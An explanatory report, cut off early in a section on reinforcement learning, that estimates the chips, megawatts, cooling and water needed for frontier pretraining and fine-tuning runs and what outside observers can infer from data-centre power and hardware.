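# The Physical Footprint of Frontier Pretraining and of Post-Training, and What Outside Observers Can Detect

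## What decides how many chips and megawatts a training run needs?

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model does better on its training examples. For the biggest models, this keeps thousands of specialised chips in a data centre busy for weeks or months. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which cooling equipment must remove from the building. Outsiders who want to know which companies or countries are training large models can look for signs of this equipment by satellite, through the electricity grid, or in the chip trade. How much there is to find depends on the size of the run, which a fairly short calculation can convert into chips and megawatts.

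### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data, usually one token (a word or part of one) at a time. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that the model does not yet follow instructions the way an assistant would.

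Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as radiological images or thousands of example answers to users' questions. Meta did six rounds of this for its Llama 3 models. In each round it collected new human judgements and new example answers, many of them written by earlier versions of the model.

Post-training is all training after pretraining, chiefly fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training moves the model towards the attempts that scored well. An automatic check is enough when an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes post-training as only "moderately compute-intensive", but attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training and to extra computation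 at the time of use, more than to larger models. The same calculation gives the chips and power needed for every stage of training.

### From FLOP to chips

The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training at around 10^26 FLOP, which would take everyone on Earth about 400 million years at one operation per second each.

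Companies often don't disclose a training run's total compute, but anyone who knows the size of the model and the amount of data can estimate it. The usual rule of thumb, which *Estimation* sets out for Epoch AI's database of notable models, is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports. Some newer designs, called mixture-of-experts models, use only part of the network for each token, so only the active parameters count in the calculation.

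The next factor is the speed of the chip. We use NVIDIA's H100 as the reference because it accounted for most of the training compute in Epoch AI's database as of May 2025. NVIDIA lists its speed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP) for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. The speed is half that without sparsity, according to a note beside the University of Tübingen's table of H100 specifications. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, so the relevant figure is about 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

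No large run reaches even that. Chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, and the share of the peak rate that a run achieves is its utilisation. Meta measured 38 to 43% for Llama 3, which is 380 to 430 teraFLOP/s per H100; Epoch AI takes 30 to 50% as typical of large runs. So:

> Chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 H100s to finish in 90 days if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 40% of its 16-bit peak. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, in which one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. Dividing 10^25 by that gives the number of chips.

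### From chips to megawatts

IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment draw. Facility power is the electricity that the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the site's power usage effectiveness, or PUE. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses 0.2 watts of overhead for each watt of IT power.

> Facility power = chips × power per chip × server and network overhead × PUE

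For Grok 4, which xAI trained on H100s, Epoch AI used 700 W per chip, a factor of 2.03 for all the other computing hardware (processors, switches and so on) and a PUE of 1.2. Multiplying these gives about 1.7 kW of site power per chip. At that rate, the 10^25 FLOP run, with its 3,200 chips, needs about 5.5 MW. This figure is calculated from standard factors, not measured at a site.

Other estimates use different factors. For its database of models, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82, because NVIDIA rates a server with eight 700 W chips at 10.2 kW, and then by a PUE of 1.08 for 2025, which it derives from Google's disclosures. For the separate dataset of GPU clusters, Epoch AI's *Estimation* also uses 1.82 but puts the PUE of specialised AI facilities at 1.14 in 2023. These methods lower the example's power to 4.4 and 4.7 MW respectively. For data centres with the later GB200 system, Epoch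 AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for switches and management machines, and 1.4 for the building. The product is 2.44, nearly the same as for Grok 4, although the individual factors differ. At that ratio, the AI chips themselves use only about 41% of the electricity.

Much of the disagreement is about which PUE to use. Operators publish an annual average, but the size of the plant depends on the worst hour of a hot day. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre hub therefore defines a "peak PUE", the site's full power capacity divided by its full IT capacity, and defaults to 1.2 for the very large cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The whole spread, from 4.4 to 5.5 MW, is about a quarter, which is modest compared with the differences the other inputs can make.

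### How far the answer moves

Changing the inputs changes the 10^25 FLOP run as follows. All figures are calculated and rounded. GB300 and Rubin are later NVIDIA chips.

| Run of 10^25 FLOP | Chips | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 3,200 | 5.5 MW |
| Same, in 30 days | 9,600 | 16 MW |
| Same, in 180 days | 1,600 | 2.7 MW |
| Same, at 30% utilisation | 4,300 | 7.4 MW |
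| Same, at 50% utilisation | 2,600 | 4.4 MW |
| Same, 8-bit, if real speed doubles | 1,600 | 2.7 MW |
| GB300, 16-bit, 40%, 90 days | 1,300 | 4.4 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit, 40%, 90 days | 800 | 2.0 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit, 40%, 90 days | 180 | 0.5 MW |

Doubling the length of a training run halves the number of chips it needs. Duration is also the input that developers control most. A developer willing to wait a year could do the same work with about 800 H100s and 1.4 MW, using almost the same total amount of electricity.

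Utilisation affects the result less because its plausible range is narrow, but large runs also lose time when they break down. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3's pretraining, most of them unexpected and most of those due to hardware. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that effective training time was a little over 90% of elapsed time. At 90%, the 90-day run takes 100 calendar days, or needs a ninth more chips to finish on time.

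Newer chips reduce the number of chips a run needs much more than they reduce its power. SemiAnalysis lists the GB300 at 2,500 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, two and a half times the H100, and 1,400 W, twice the H100's draw. With the 2.44 multiplier, the run needs 60% fewer chips but only 20% less power. The 4.4 MW estimate for the GB300 may be somewhat high, because SemiAnalysis gives an "all-in" 2.12 kW per chip, and if that already covers cooling, the run needs 2.7 MW. NVIDIA's sheet again counts sparsity, so it shows 360 petaFLOP/s for a rack of 72 chips, or 5,000 teraFLOP/s each, exactly double the SemiAnalysis figure. For Rubin, NVIDIA quotes 4,000 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 40,000 chips in a 100 MW data centre, or 2.5 kW per chip. That power figure is a vendor's number for an optimised design, and real sites may well need more.

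Number format is the hardest input to determine from outside. Chips work faster but less precisely on shorter numbers, and an H100's peak speed doubles from 16 bits to 8. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, but that doesn't mean they run twice as fast. Meta pre-trained Llama 4 Behemoth in 8-bit format on 32,000 GPUs and got 390 teraFLOP/s from each, no better than it had managed with Llama 3 in 16 bits. If those GPUs were H100s, utilisation had fallen to about 20% of the 8-bit peak. The comparison is imperfect because Behemoth was a mixture-of-experts model, which is harder to run efficiently, but it is a good reason to distrust any estimate that simply doubles the speed. Number format makes a larger difference on Rubin, where the peak rises from 4,000 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits to 17,500 at 8 bits and 35,000 at 4 bits. The half-megawatt figure in the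 last row of the table is a limiting case, in which a developer uses Rubin's 8-bit rate as efficiently as Meta used 16-bit arithmetic on the H100.

Analysts usually compare sites that use different chips by converting their computing capacity to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI adds up the peak 8-bit rate of all the chips at a site, without sparsity, and divides by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. By this measure, a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e and a Rubin as 8.8. The ratios depend on the number format, and on 16-bit work a Rubin is worth only about four H100s. The power needed per H100e also varies by chip, so 100 MW can power about 59,000 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 350,000 if they are Rubins.

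### Peak power and average power

The power formula uses each chip's maximum rating, so it gives peak power. Real runs draw less for much of the time, because chips idle while they wait for one another and the whole run slows when it saves a copy of its state or restarts after a fault. Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, describes power spiking and falling every second or two, in step with the stages of the computation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that tens of thousands of Meta's GPUs sometimes paused or resumed together during training, causing instant swings in power across the data centre "on the order of tens of megawatts".

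Epoch AI assumes that average power draw during training is about three quarters of the peak. In the 10^25 example, the average is 4.1 MW, which adds up to about 8.9 GWh of electricity over 90 days. Builders size substations, backup generators and cooling for the peak, so photographs and permits indicate the 5.5 MW peak. A month of meter readings gives the average, so an observer has to divide that average by 0.75 before comparing it with the site's capacity.

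### From megawatts back to FLOP

An outsider will more often know the power of a site than the size of the run inside it. The same two formulas work in that direction:

> Largest run = (facility power ÷ facility power per chip) × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a site has 100 MW of facility power and runs H100s. Dividing by the PUE of 1.2 leaves 83 MW for IT equipment. Each chip, with its share of servers and network, uses 1.42 kW, so the site can power about 59,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, they complete about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP per megawatt of facility power.

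That figure is a ceiling, because it assumes that every chip on the site works on a single run for the full three months. Epoch AI acknowledges that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre, it sometimes cannot tell who uses the site or how much of it they use. The ceiling is also much higher with newer chips. The 40,000 Rubins that NVIDIA fits into the same 100 MW could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. At 8 bits they could reach 1.1 × 10^27 if utilisation dropped to 20%, as Behemoth's apparently did, and 2.2 × 10^27 if it stayed at 40%. An observer who knows the megawatts but not the chip or the number format can therefore be wrong about the largest possible run by a factor of twelve.

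## How large is the plant behind a pretraining run of 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP?

Ten times the FLOP takes ten times the chips if the number of days stays the same. The table below extends the 10^25 example to 10^27 FLOP, again with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. The GB300 represents current chips. It belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the generation installed at OpenAI's largest operating site.

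| Run | Chips, 90 days | Peak facility power, 90 days | Peak heat from IT equipment, 90 days | Electricity, either duration | Chips, 180 days | Peak facility power, 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, H100 | 3,200 | 5.5 MW | 4.6 MW | 8.9 GWh | 1,600 | 2.7 MW |
| 10^26, H100 | 32,000 | 55 MW | 46 MW | 89 GWh | 16,000 | 27 MW |
| 10^27, H100 | 320,000 | 550 MW | 460 MW | 890 GWh | 160,000 | 270 MW |
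| 10^25, GB300 | 1,300 | 4.4 MW | 3.1 MW | 7.1 GWh | 640 | 2.2 MW |
| 10^26, GB300 | 13,000 | 44 MW | 31 MW | 71 GWh | 6,400 | 22 MW |
| 10^27, GB300 | 130,000 | 440 MW | 310 MW | 710 GWh | 64,000 | 220 MW |

All of these figures are calculated, not measured. The electricity column assumes that average draw is three quarters of the peak. For the largest H100 run, that average is about 410 MW, or about half the roughly 800 MW that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives as San Diego's average.

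*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100 GPUs in a single data-centre building, 16 to a rack. At that density, the 10^25 run fills about 200 racks, or about an eighth of the building. The 10^26 run needs 2,000 racks, or one and a third buildings, and the 10^27 run needs thirteen buildings. GB300 racks hold 72 chips each, so the same three runs need only about 18, 180 and 1,800 of them.

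The GB300 power figures are probably too high. Plans for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, included 400,000 Blackwell chips, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit. Epoch AI now estimates the site's IT power at 824 MW, or 2.06 kW per chip, compared with 2.44 kW in the table. With another 20 to 40% for cooling and power losses, the 10^26 run would need 32 to 37 MW instead of 44 MW. EPRI's figure for the B200, another Blackwell chip, is lower still, at close to 2 kW with everything included, or about 28 MW for the run.

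The table also rests on the doubtful assumption that a run ten times as large is no harder to keep going. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey of the engineering literature, collects failure counts from several runs. Meta's earlier OPT model had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 GPUs, while Llama 3 had 466 in 54 days on 16,384. Llama 3's rate per chip was less than a fifth of OPT's. But at that rate, a run on 32,000 H100s would still be interrupted about 17 times a day, and one on 320,000 every eight or nine minutes. One fault can halt the whole job, because the chips work in step. A 10^27 run on H100s would therefore need much more reliable hardware, or software that carries on without the failed machines. Using fewer, faster chips would also help.

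### Testing the table on real runs

Developers disclose different things about their runs, so the easiest common measure is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. The next table compares the chip-hours each run would need at the standard rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s with the number it used, as far as outsiders know.

| Run | Training FLOP | Chip-hours at the standard rate | Chip-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
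| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24, calculated from disclosed inputs | 2.3 million | 2.7 million, disclosed |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24, developers' estimate | 4.7 million | 6 million, or 8.8 million with overheads, developers' estimates |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25, disclosed | 26 million | Up to 35 million, from disclosed chips and an outside figure for the duration |
| Grok 3 | 4 × 10^26, estimated | 280 million | About 290 million, estimated |
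| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26, estimated | 350 million | 246 million, estimated |

DeepSeek-V3, from China's DeepSeek, falls just below the range and has the best documentation. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Each chip averaged about 340 teraFLOP/s, less than Meta got from its H100s in 16-bit training, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. As with Llama 4 Behemoth, the faster format did not double the actual speed. At 1.7 kW per chip, the cluster needed about 3.5 MW; EPRI's figure is around 3 MW.

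Apertus, an open model trained at CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, shows how much GPU time overheads can add. The developers' report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates that the main run of the 70-billion-parameter version used around 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures, downtime and the slow early stretch. It estimates a realistic schedule, with overheads, of 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, nearly twice what the standard rate predicts. The report also puts the electricity for computing at 5 GWh, assuming 560 W for each module of processor and GPU. The table's method gives 6 GWh for the entire site, including cooling, so that figure is almost certainly too low for this run.

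Llama 3.1 405B falls inside the range. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 of the 24,576 H100s in the cluster. At 400 teraFLOP/s each, 16,384 chips would have needed 67 days of continuous running, but EPRI gives the duration as 90 days. Interruptions explain part of the gap, and a period on fewer chips may also contribute, since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also lists a configuration with 8,192 GPUs. Peak facility power for 16,384 chips is about 28 MW, and the run's electricity use is at least 34 GWh. Both figures are calculated, whereas Meta disclosed the FLOP and the number of chips.

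All three runs took more chip-hours than the standard rate predicts, from about 17% more for DeepSeek-V3 to nearly 90% more for Apertus once its overheads are included. A developer planning a first large run should probably add a third to the table's figure for chips or days. An observer estimating the biggest run a site could have completed should keep the table's figures, because a very good team might reach them.

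Nearly all the figures for xAI's two Grok models are estimates. EPRI puts Grok 3's training run at roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP, on at least 100,000 H100s for perhaps 120 days, at the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. These figures match the standard rate almost exactly, but the match is weak evidence if the FLOP estimate was calculated from the number of chips and days. The power figure is a better test. EPRI puts the site's peak capacity at around 150 MW with 100,000 H100s, while the table's 1.7 kW per chip implies 170 MW.

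Grok 4's training run was larger still, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 246 million H100-hours, 310 GWh of electricity and about 750 million litres of water. These figures include a reinforcement learning stage as well as pretraining. The run would take 102 days on 100,000 chips or 51 days on 200,000. Colossus doubled to 200,000 GPUs during 2025, and EPRI says it is unclear how many were running when xAI trained Grok 4, so peak facility power could have been anywhere from 170 to 340 MW.

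The estimates of Grok 4's training compute and chip time do not fit together well. Dividing 5 × 10^26 FLOP by 246 million H100-hours gives 565 teraFLOP/s per chip, which is 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak and above the usual range. The same rate is an ordinary 29% of the 8-bit peak, so xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Epoch AI warns that both rest largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague".

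Even less public information is available about models released in 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known training run. The only figure found for a 2026 model is on *Power & grid demand*, a third-party web page that reproduces Epoch AI's list. It gives 10^25.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^25, for Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor. If that is right, 13,000 H100s drawing 22 MW could complete all of the model's training in 90 days. This figure is weak evidence, and it can't be used to estimate the compute behind the leading laboratories' largest models.

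### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so a hall of servers drawing 46 MW gives off as much heat as tens of thousands of electric heaters. One cooling system carries the heat from the chips out of the hall, and another releases it outdoors. Descriptions of data centres often don't distinguish the two, although a developer can choose them separately.

Air can carry the heat out of the racks if they are not too dense. A rack with two H100 servers draws about 20 kW. To remove that heat with air that warms by 10°C, fans must push about 1.7 cubic metres through the rack every second. A GB300 rack draws around 150 kW, going by the server factor in Epoch AI's estimates, and would need more than 12 cubic metres a second, which is not practical in a cabinet of that size. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so 3.6 litres a second is enough.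 In the usual arrangement, as Ostrovsky describes it, liquid flows through metal plates that absorb the heat, leaves the rack, and passes the heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

The outdoor equipment differs most in size and water use. An air-cooled chiller is a large refrigerator that cools the building's water loop and blows the heat into the outside air through coils and fans. The water recirculates, so the chiller consumes almost none, but its compressors use a lot of electricity. If a chiller moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity, the 10^26 run on H100s needs 11 or 12 MW for the chillers alone. That exceeds the 9 MW that a PUE of 1.2 allows for all overheads, which helps explain why Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for most operators. A large chiller typically removes 1.5 MW of heat, so this run needs about 30 of them. The 10^25 run needs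 three or four, and the 10^27 run about 300. Operators also install spares.

Evaporative cooling towers use water to save electricity. Warm water trickles down through moving air, part of it evaporates, and the rest comes out cooler. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.68 kWh of heat, so a tower that cools only by evaporation loses roughly 1.5 litres for each kWh of heat it removes. Operators must also regularly drain some of the remaining water because minerals build up in it. Epoch AI uses an average of 1.8 litres per kWh for data centres. At that rate, the 10^26 run on H100s consumes 160 million litres over 90 days, or 1.8 million litres a day. The 10^25 run uses a tenth of that, and the 10^27 run ten times as much.

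Liquid-cooled racks still need outdoor equipment, but it can be simpler. The coolant can run much warmer than the air in a conventional server hall, so for much of the year it is hotter than the outside air. The operator can then send it through a dry cooler, a large radiator with fans, and leave the compressors off. A dry cooler consumes no water and little electricity, but it takes up a lot of space, and in a hot climate the operator may still need chillers or evaporative cooling during the hottest weeks.

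CSCS cools its machines with water from Lake Lugano. According to *Apertus*, the water runs in a closed cycle and all of it returns to the lake, so the site consumes none. This cooling method works only beside a suitable lake, river or sea.

An observer who doesn't know the cooling system can therefore infer little about the size of a run from its water use. Epoch AI's figure of 750 million litres for Grok 4 includes about 190 million for the gas-fired power supply rather than for cooling the chips. Epoch AI estimated the other 560 million by multiplying the electricity used by the industry average for water use per unit of electricity, not by measuring water use at Memphis. If Colossus used dry cooling, the same training run would have consumed almost no water at the site.

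### How fast the runs have grown

The power needed for the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.2 a year since 2018, according to EPRI. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing 22 MW, and Grok 3 was trained two years later with about 150 MW. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 to 100 days. The H100 table gives only 10 or 11 MW for a run of that size and length, so GPT-4's older chips roughly doubled the power needed.

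Training compute has grown faster than power, by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Chips have become more efficient, and developers have let their runs go on for longer. EPRI's simple version of the calculation is:

> Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

With compute growing fourfold a year, duration by 26% and efficiency by 40%, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, a year. EPRI measures a similar factor, 2.2, directly from the clusters.

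EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly from now on, by 10 to 20% a year. Many recent runs have lasted around 100 days, and the longest disclosed among recent large models, Falcon-180B, took 180. Long runs miss out on improvements in chips and methods made after they start. EPRI cites a calculation by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues that no run should last beyond 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who started later with better technology would finish at the same time with a better model. In practice, rivals release new models every few months, so developers face pressure to stop much earlier. The 180-day columns in the table are therefore plausible, but they assume a developer willing to wait longer than many have.

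If runs can't get much longer, further growth in compute has to come from using more chips at once. EPRI combines its slower growth in run duration with efficiency gains of 33 to 52% a year, the upper figure assuming a general move to 8-bit numbers. Power then grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. At that rate, the power needed for a single run would rise from about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025 to 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030. Epoch AI publishes the same range, but it wrote both forecasts, so they aren't independent. Epoch AI also cautions that the forecast does not model in detail whether anyone can supply that much power.

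The weakest assumption is that compute will keep growing more than fourfold a year. EPRI concedes that developers who run into limits on duration may accept slower growth. The public record shows some sign of a slowdown. On the 4.2-fold trend, the 4 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 3 in February 2025 should have been followed by a 10^27 run by about October 2025, and by one near 5 × 10^27 by November 2026. Nobody has publicly identified either. Developers may have trained such models and disclosed too little for anyone to estimate their compute, or they may have put their new chips to other uses. The list on *Power & grid demand* has GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the earlier GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^26, so a company's newest model doesn't always come from its largest run.

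The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a factor of 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI. Computing capacity has grown faster because chips have also improved. Epoch AI finds that the record in H100e has doubled every seven months. The table shows the four largest sites by IT power that had NVIDIA or Amazon chips and a published computing capacity in November 2026. The last column is calculated by assuming that every chip on the site works on one run and that each H100e sustains the standard 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

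| Site | Owner | IT power | Computing capacity | Days for a 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 35 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 26 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 28 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 38 |

The capacity figures are Epoch AI's estimates. About 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong. Facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power across the 96 sites Epoch AI covers.

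A run of 10^27 FLOP would be twice the size of the largest publicly identified run, but Colossus 2 could complete it in less than a month. Some planned sites are about twice as large as today's. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will have 2,263 MW of IT power and New Carlisle will have 1,925 MW. Those plans match EPRI's forecast for 2028 but fall well short of its forecast for 2030. The upper end of the 2030 forecast, 16 GW, is more than double the output of the largest power plant in the United States, which Ostrovsky puts at around 7 GW. A run that drew 16 GW would almost certainly have to use several campuses.

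The power a run needs depends heavily on the chips. New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, needs about 1.3 kW of IT power per H100e, and Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kW. Chinese chips appear to need more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2, or about 78,000 H100e. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 150 MW, or 1.9 kW per H100e if the site has not shrunk since. At that ratio, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 620 MW of IT power, compared with 270 MW at Colossus 2's ratio. The comparison is rough because it depends on the number format and uses figures from different months, but it suggests that a developer confined to Chinese chips would need a plant more than twice as large as one using Colossus 2's chips.

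### The run is only part of the campus

A training run on a gigawatt campus may use less than a gigawatt. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them for training. The Llama 3 run used two thirds of its cluster. EPRI expects some companies to build more capacity than any single run needs so that they have it if they want it. The campus that Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic could support one enormous run, but Amazon could also use it to train smaller models or serve users.

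Serving users (inference) takes a large share of all AI computing, and so do experiments, the smaller training runs that researchers use to test ideas before committing to a final design. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, but the evidence for this is patchy. EPRI cites a report that OpenAI projected spending $3 billion on computing to train models in 2024, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. It also cites a 2022 Facebook paper that put inference at 70% of AI power capacity, training at 20% and experiments at 10%. The split clearly varies widely between companies and has probably changed since.

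The final run is a small part of the computing used to develop a model. Ostrovsky shows estimates for three developers, OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, in which final training runs made up less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* prices the model's official training at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments. Many experiments are tiny. To choose the size of Llama 3, Meta trained a series of small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, and its 16,384 GPUs could have finished the largest in 25 minutes. Other experiments may occupy a good part of a cluster for weeks.

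If Colossus 2 followed the equal split, with a third of its chips on one training run and the rest on other work, that third could complete 10^27 FLOP in 78 days. The run would use about 315 MW of the site's 946 MW of IT power. A 10^26 run over the same period would need about 3% of the site's chips.

When a run ends, EPRI expects operators to move the chips to other work because they cost too much to leave idle, so a large cluster's power demand should stay fairly continuous. Operators may also rent the chips to another company. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of the original Colossus, where xAI trained Grok 4, and Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as the users of Colossus 2.

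## How large are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs?

Fine-tuning involves the same arithmetic for each token as pretraining, so the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens still applies. But a fine-tuning set may have only a few million tokens, while pretraining sets run to trillions.

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels, takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP per pass. That is 29 H100-hours at the standard rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. One server with eight H100s finishes a pass in about 3.6 hours and draws about 14 kW at peak, including cooling. The job uses about 37 kWh, a little more than an average American home uses in a day. The 10^25 FLOP pretraining run takes about 240,000 times as much compute.

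### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The example assumes that the job fits in one server's memory. Whether it does depends on the method. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. In the usual setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes and its latest correction another 2. The optimiser, the program that applies the corrections, also keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past corrections, at 4 bytes each. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.12 TB for the 70-billion-parameter model. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the developer needs 14 chips just to hold this data, and more for the intermediate results of each calculation. The job therefore needs at least two servers and 27 kW, although it still takes 29 chip-hours. A developer can fit it on one server by storing the running averages less precisely or moving some data to the server's ordinary memory, though this usually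 slows the job.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. A model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two much thinner matrices:

> New matrix = W + B × A

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million numbers. B might have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 8,192 columns, so together they hold 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Only B and A need corrections and running averages. The 70-billion-parameter model then needs 140 GB for its frozen parameters and a few gigabytes for what the optimiser tracks, which fits comfortably on four H100s. If the developer also compresses the frozen parameters to 4 bits each, they take 35 GB, and one chip may be enough.

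LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Every token must still pass through the whole model, and the error must still travel back through every layer. The developer skips only the calculation of corrections for the frozen parameters, which is about a third of the work. This reduces the example run from 29 H100-hours to about 19, or five hours on four chips drawing 7 kW.

Memory matters even more for mixture-of-experts models, because compute depends on the active parameters but all the parameters have to be in memory. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. One pass over the same 100 million tokens takes 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, less than half of what the 70-billion-parameter model needs. But full fine-tuning needs 16.6 TB of memory, which requires 208 H100s in 26 servers, drawing about 350 kW. At the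 standard rate, they could finish the job in about four minutes.

### Fine-tuning jobs that developers have described

One of the smallest well-known examples is s1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned in 2025. They reported using 16 H100s for 26 minutes. That is 7 H100-hours, with a peak power draw of about 27 kW.

Larger jobs use more text, often written by another model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuning stage of 32 billion tokens on 32 H100 servers. Training the paper's 8-billion-parameter model on that much text takes 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. With eight chips per server, the job takes a little over four hours at the standard rate and draws about 440 kW.

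DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, and each model went through the set two or three times, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, so training the largest of these models, with 70 billion parameters, took roughly 4 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about a hundred times as much as in the worked example. A cluster of 64 H100s drawing 110 kW could still do it in two or three days.

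The American company Prime Intellect did more fine-tuning for its own reasoning model. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) lists 217 billion tokens for the first of two fine-tuning stages, which used all 512 of the company's H200s. The H200 has the H100's computing speed but more memory. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Z.ai with about 12 billion active parameters, so one pass over the tokens took around 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the standard rate, that would take 21 hours at 0.9 MW, though a mixture-of-experts model probably took longer. The pass used more compute than the largest test model that Meta trained from scratch while designing Llama 3.

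### How a reinforcement learning run works

In RL the model generates its own training data, which complicates the calculation. At each step of INTELLECT-3's RL training, for example, the current model attempts each of 256 problems 16 times, for a total of 4,096 attempts. Each attempt can be up to 65,536 tokens long, including the model's reasoning.

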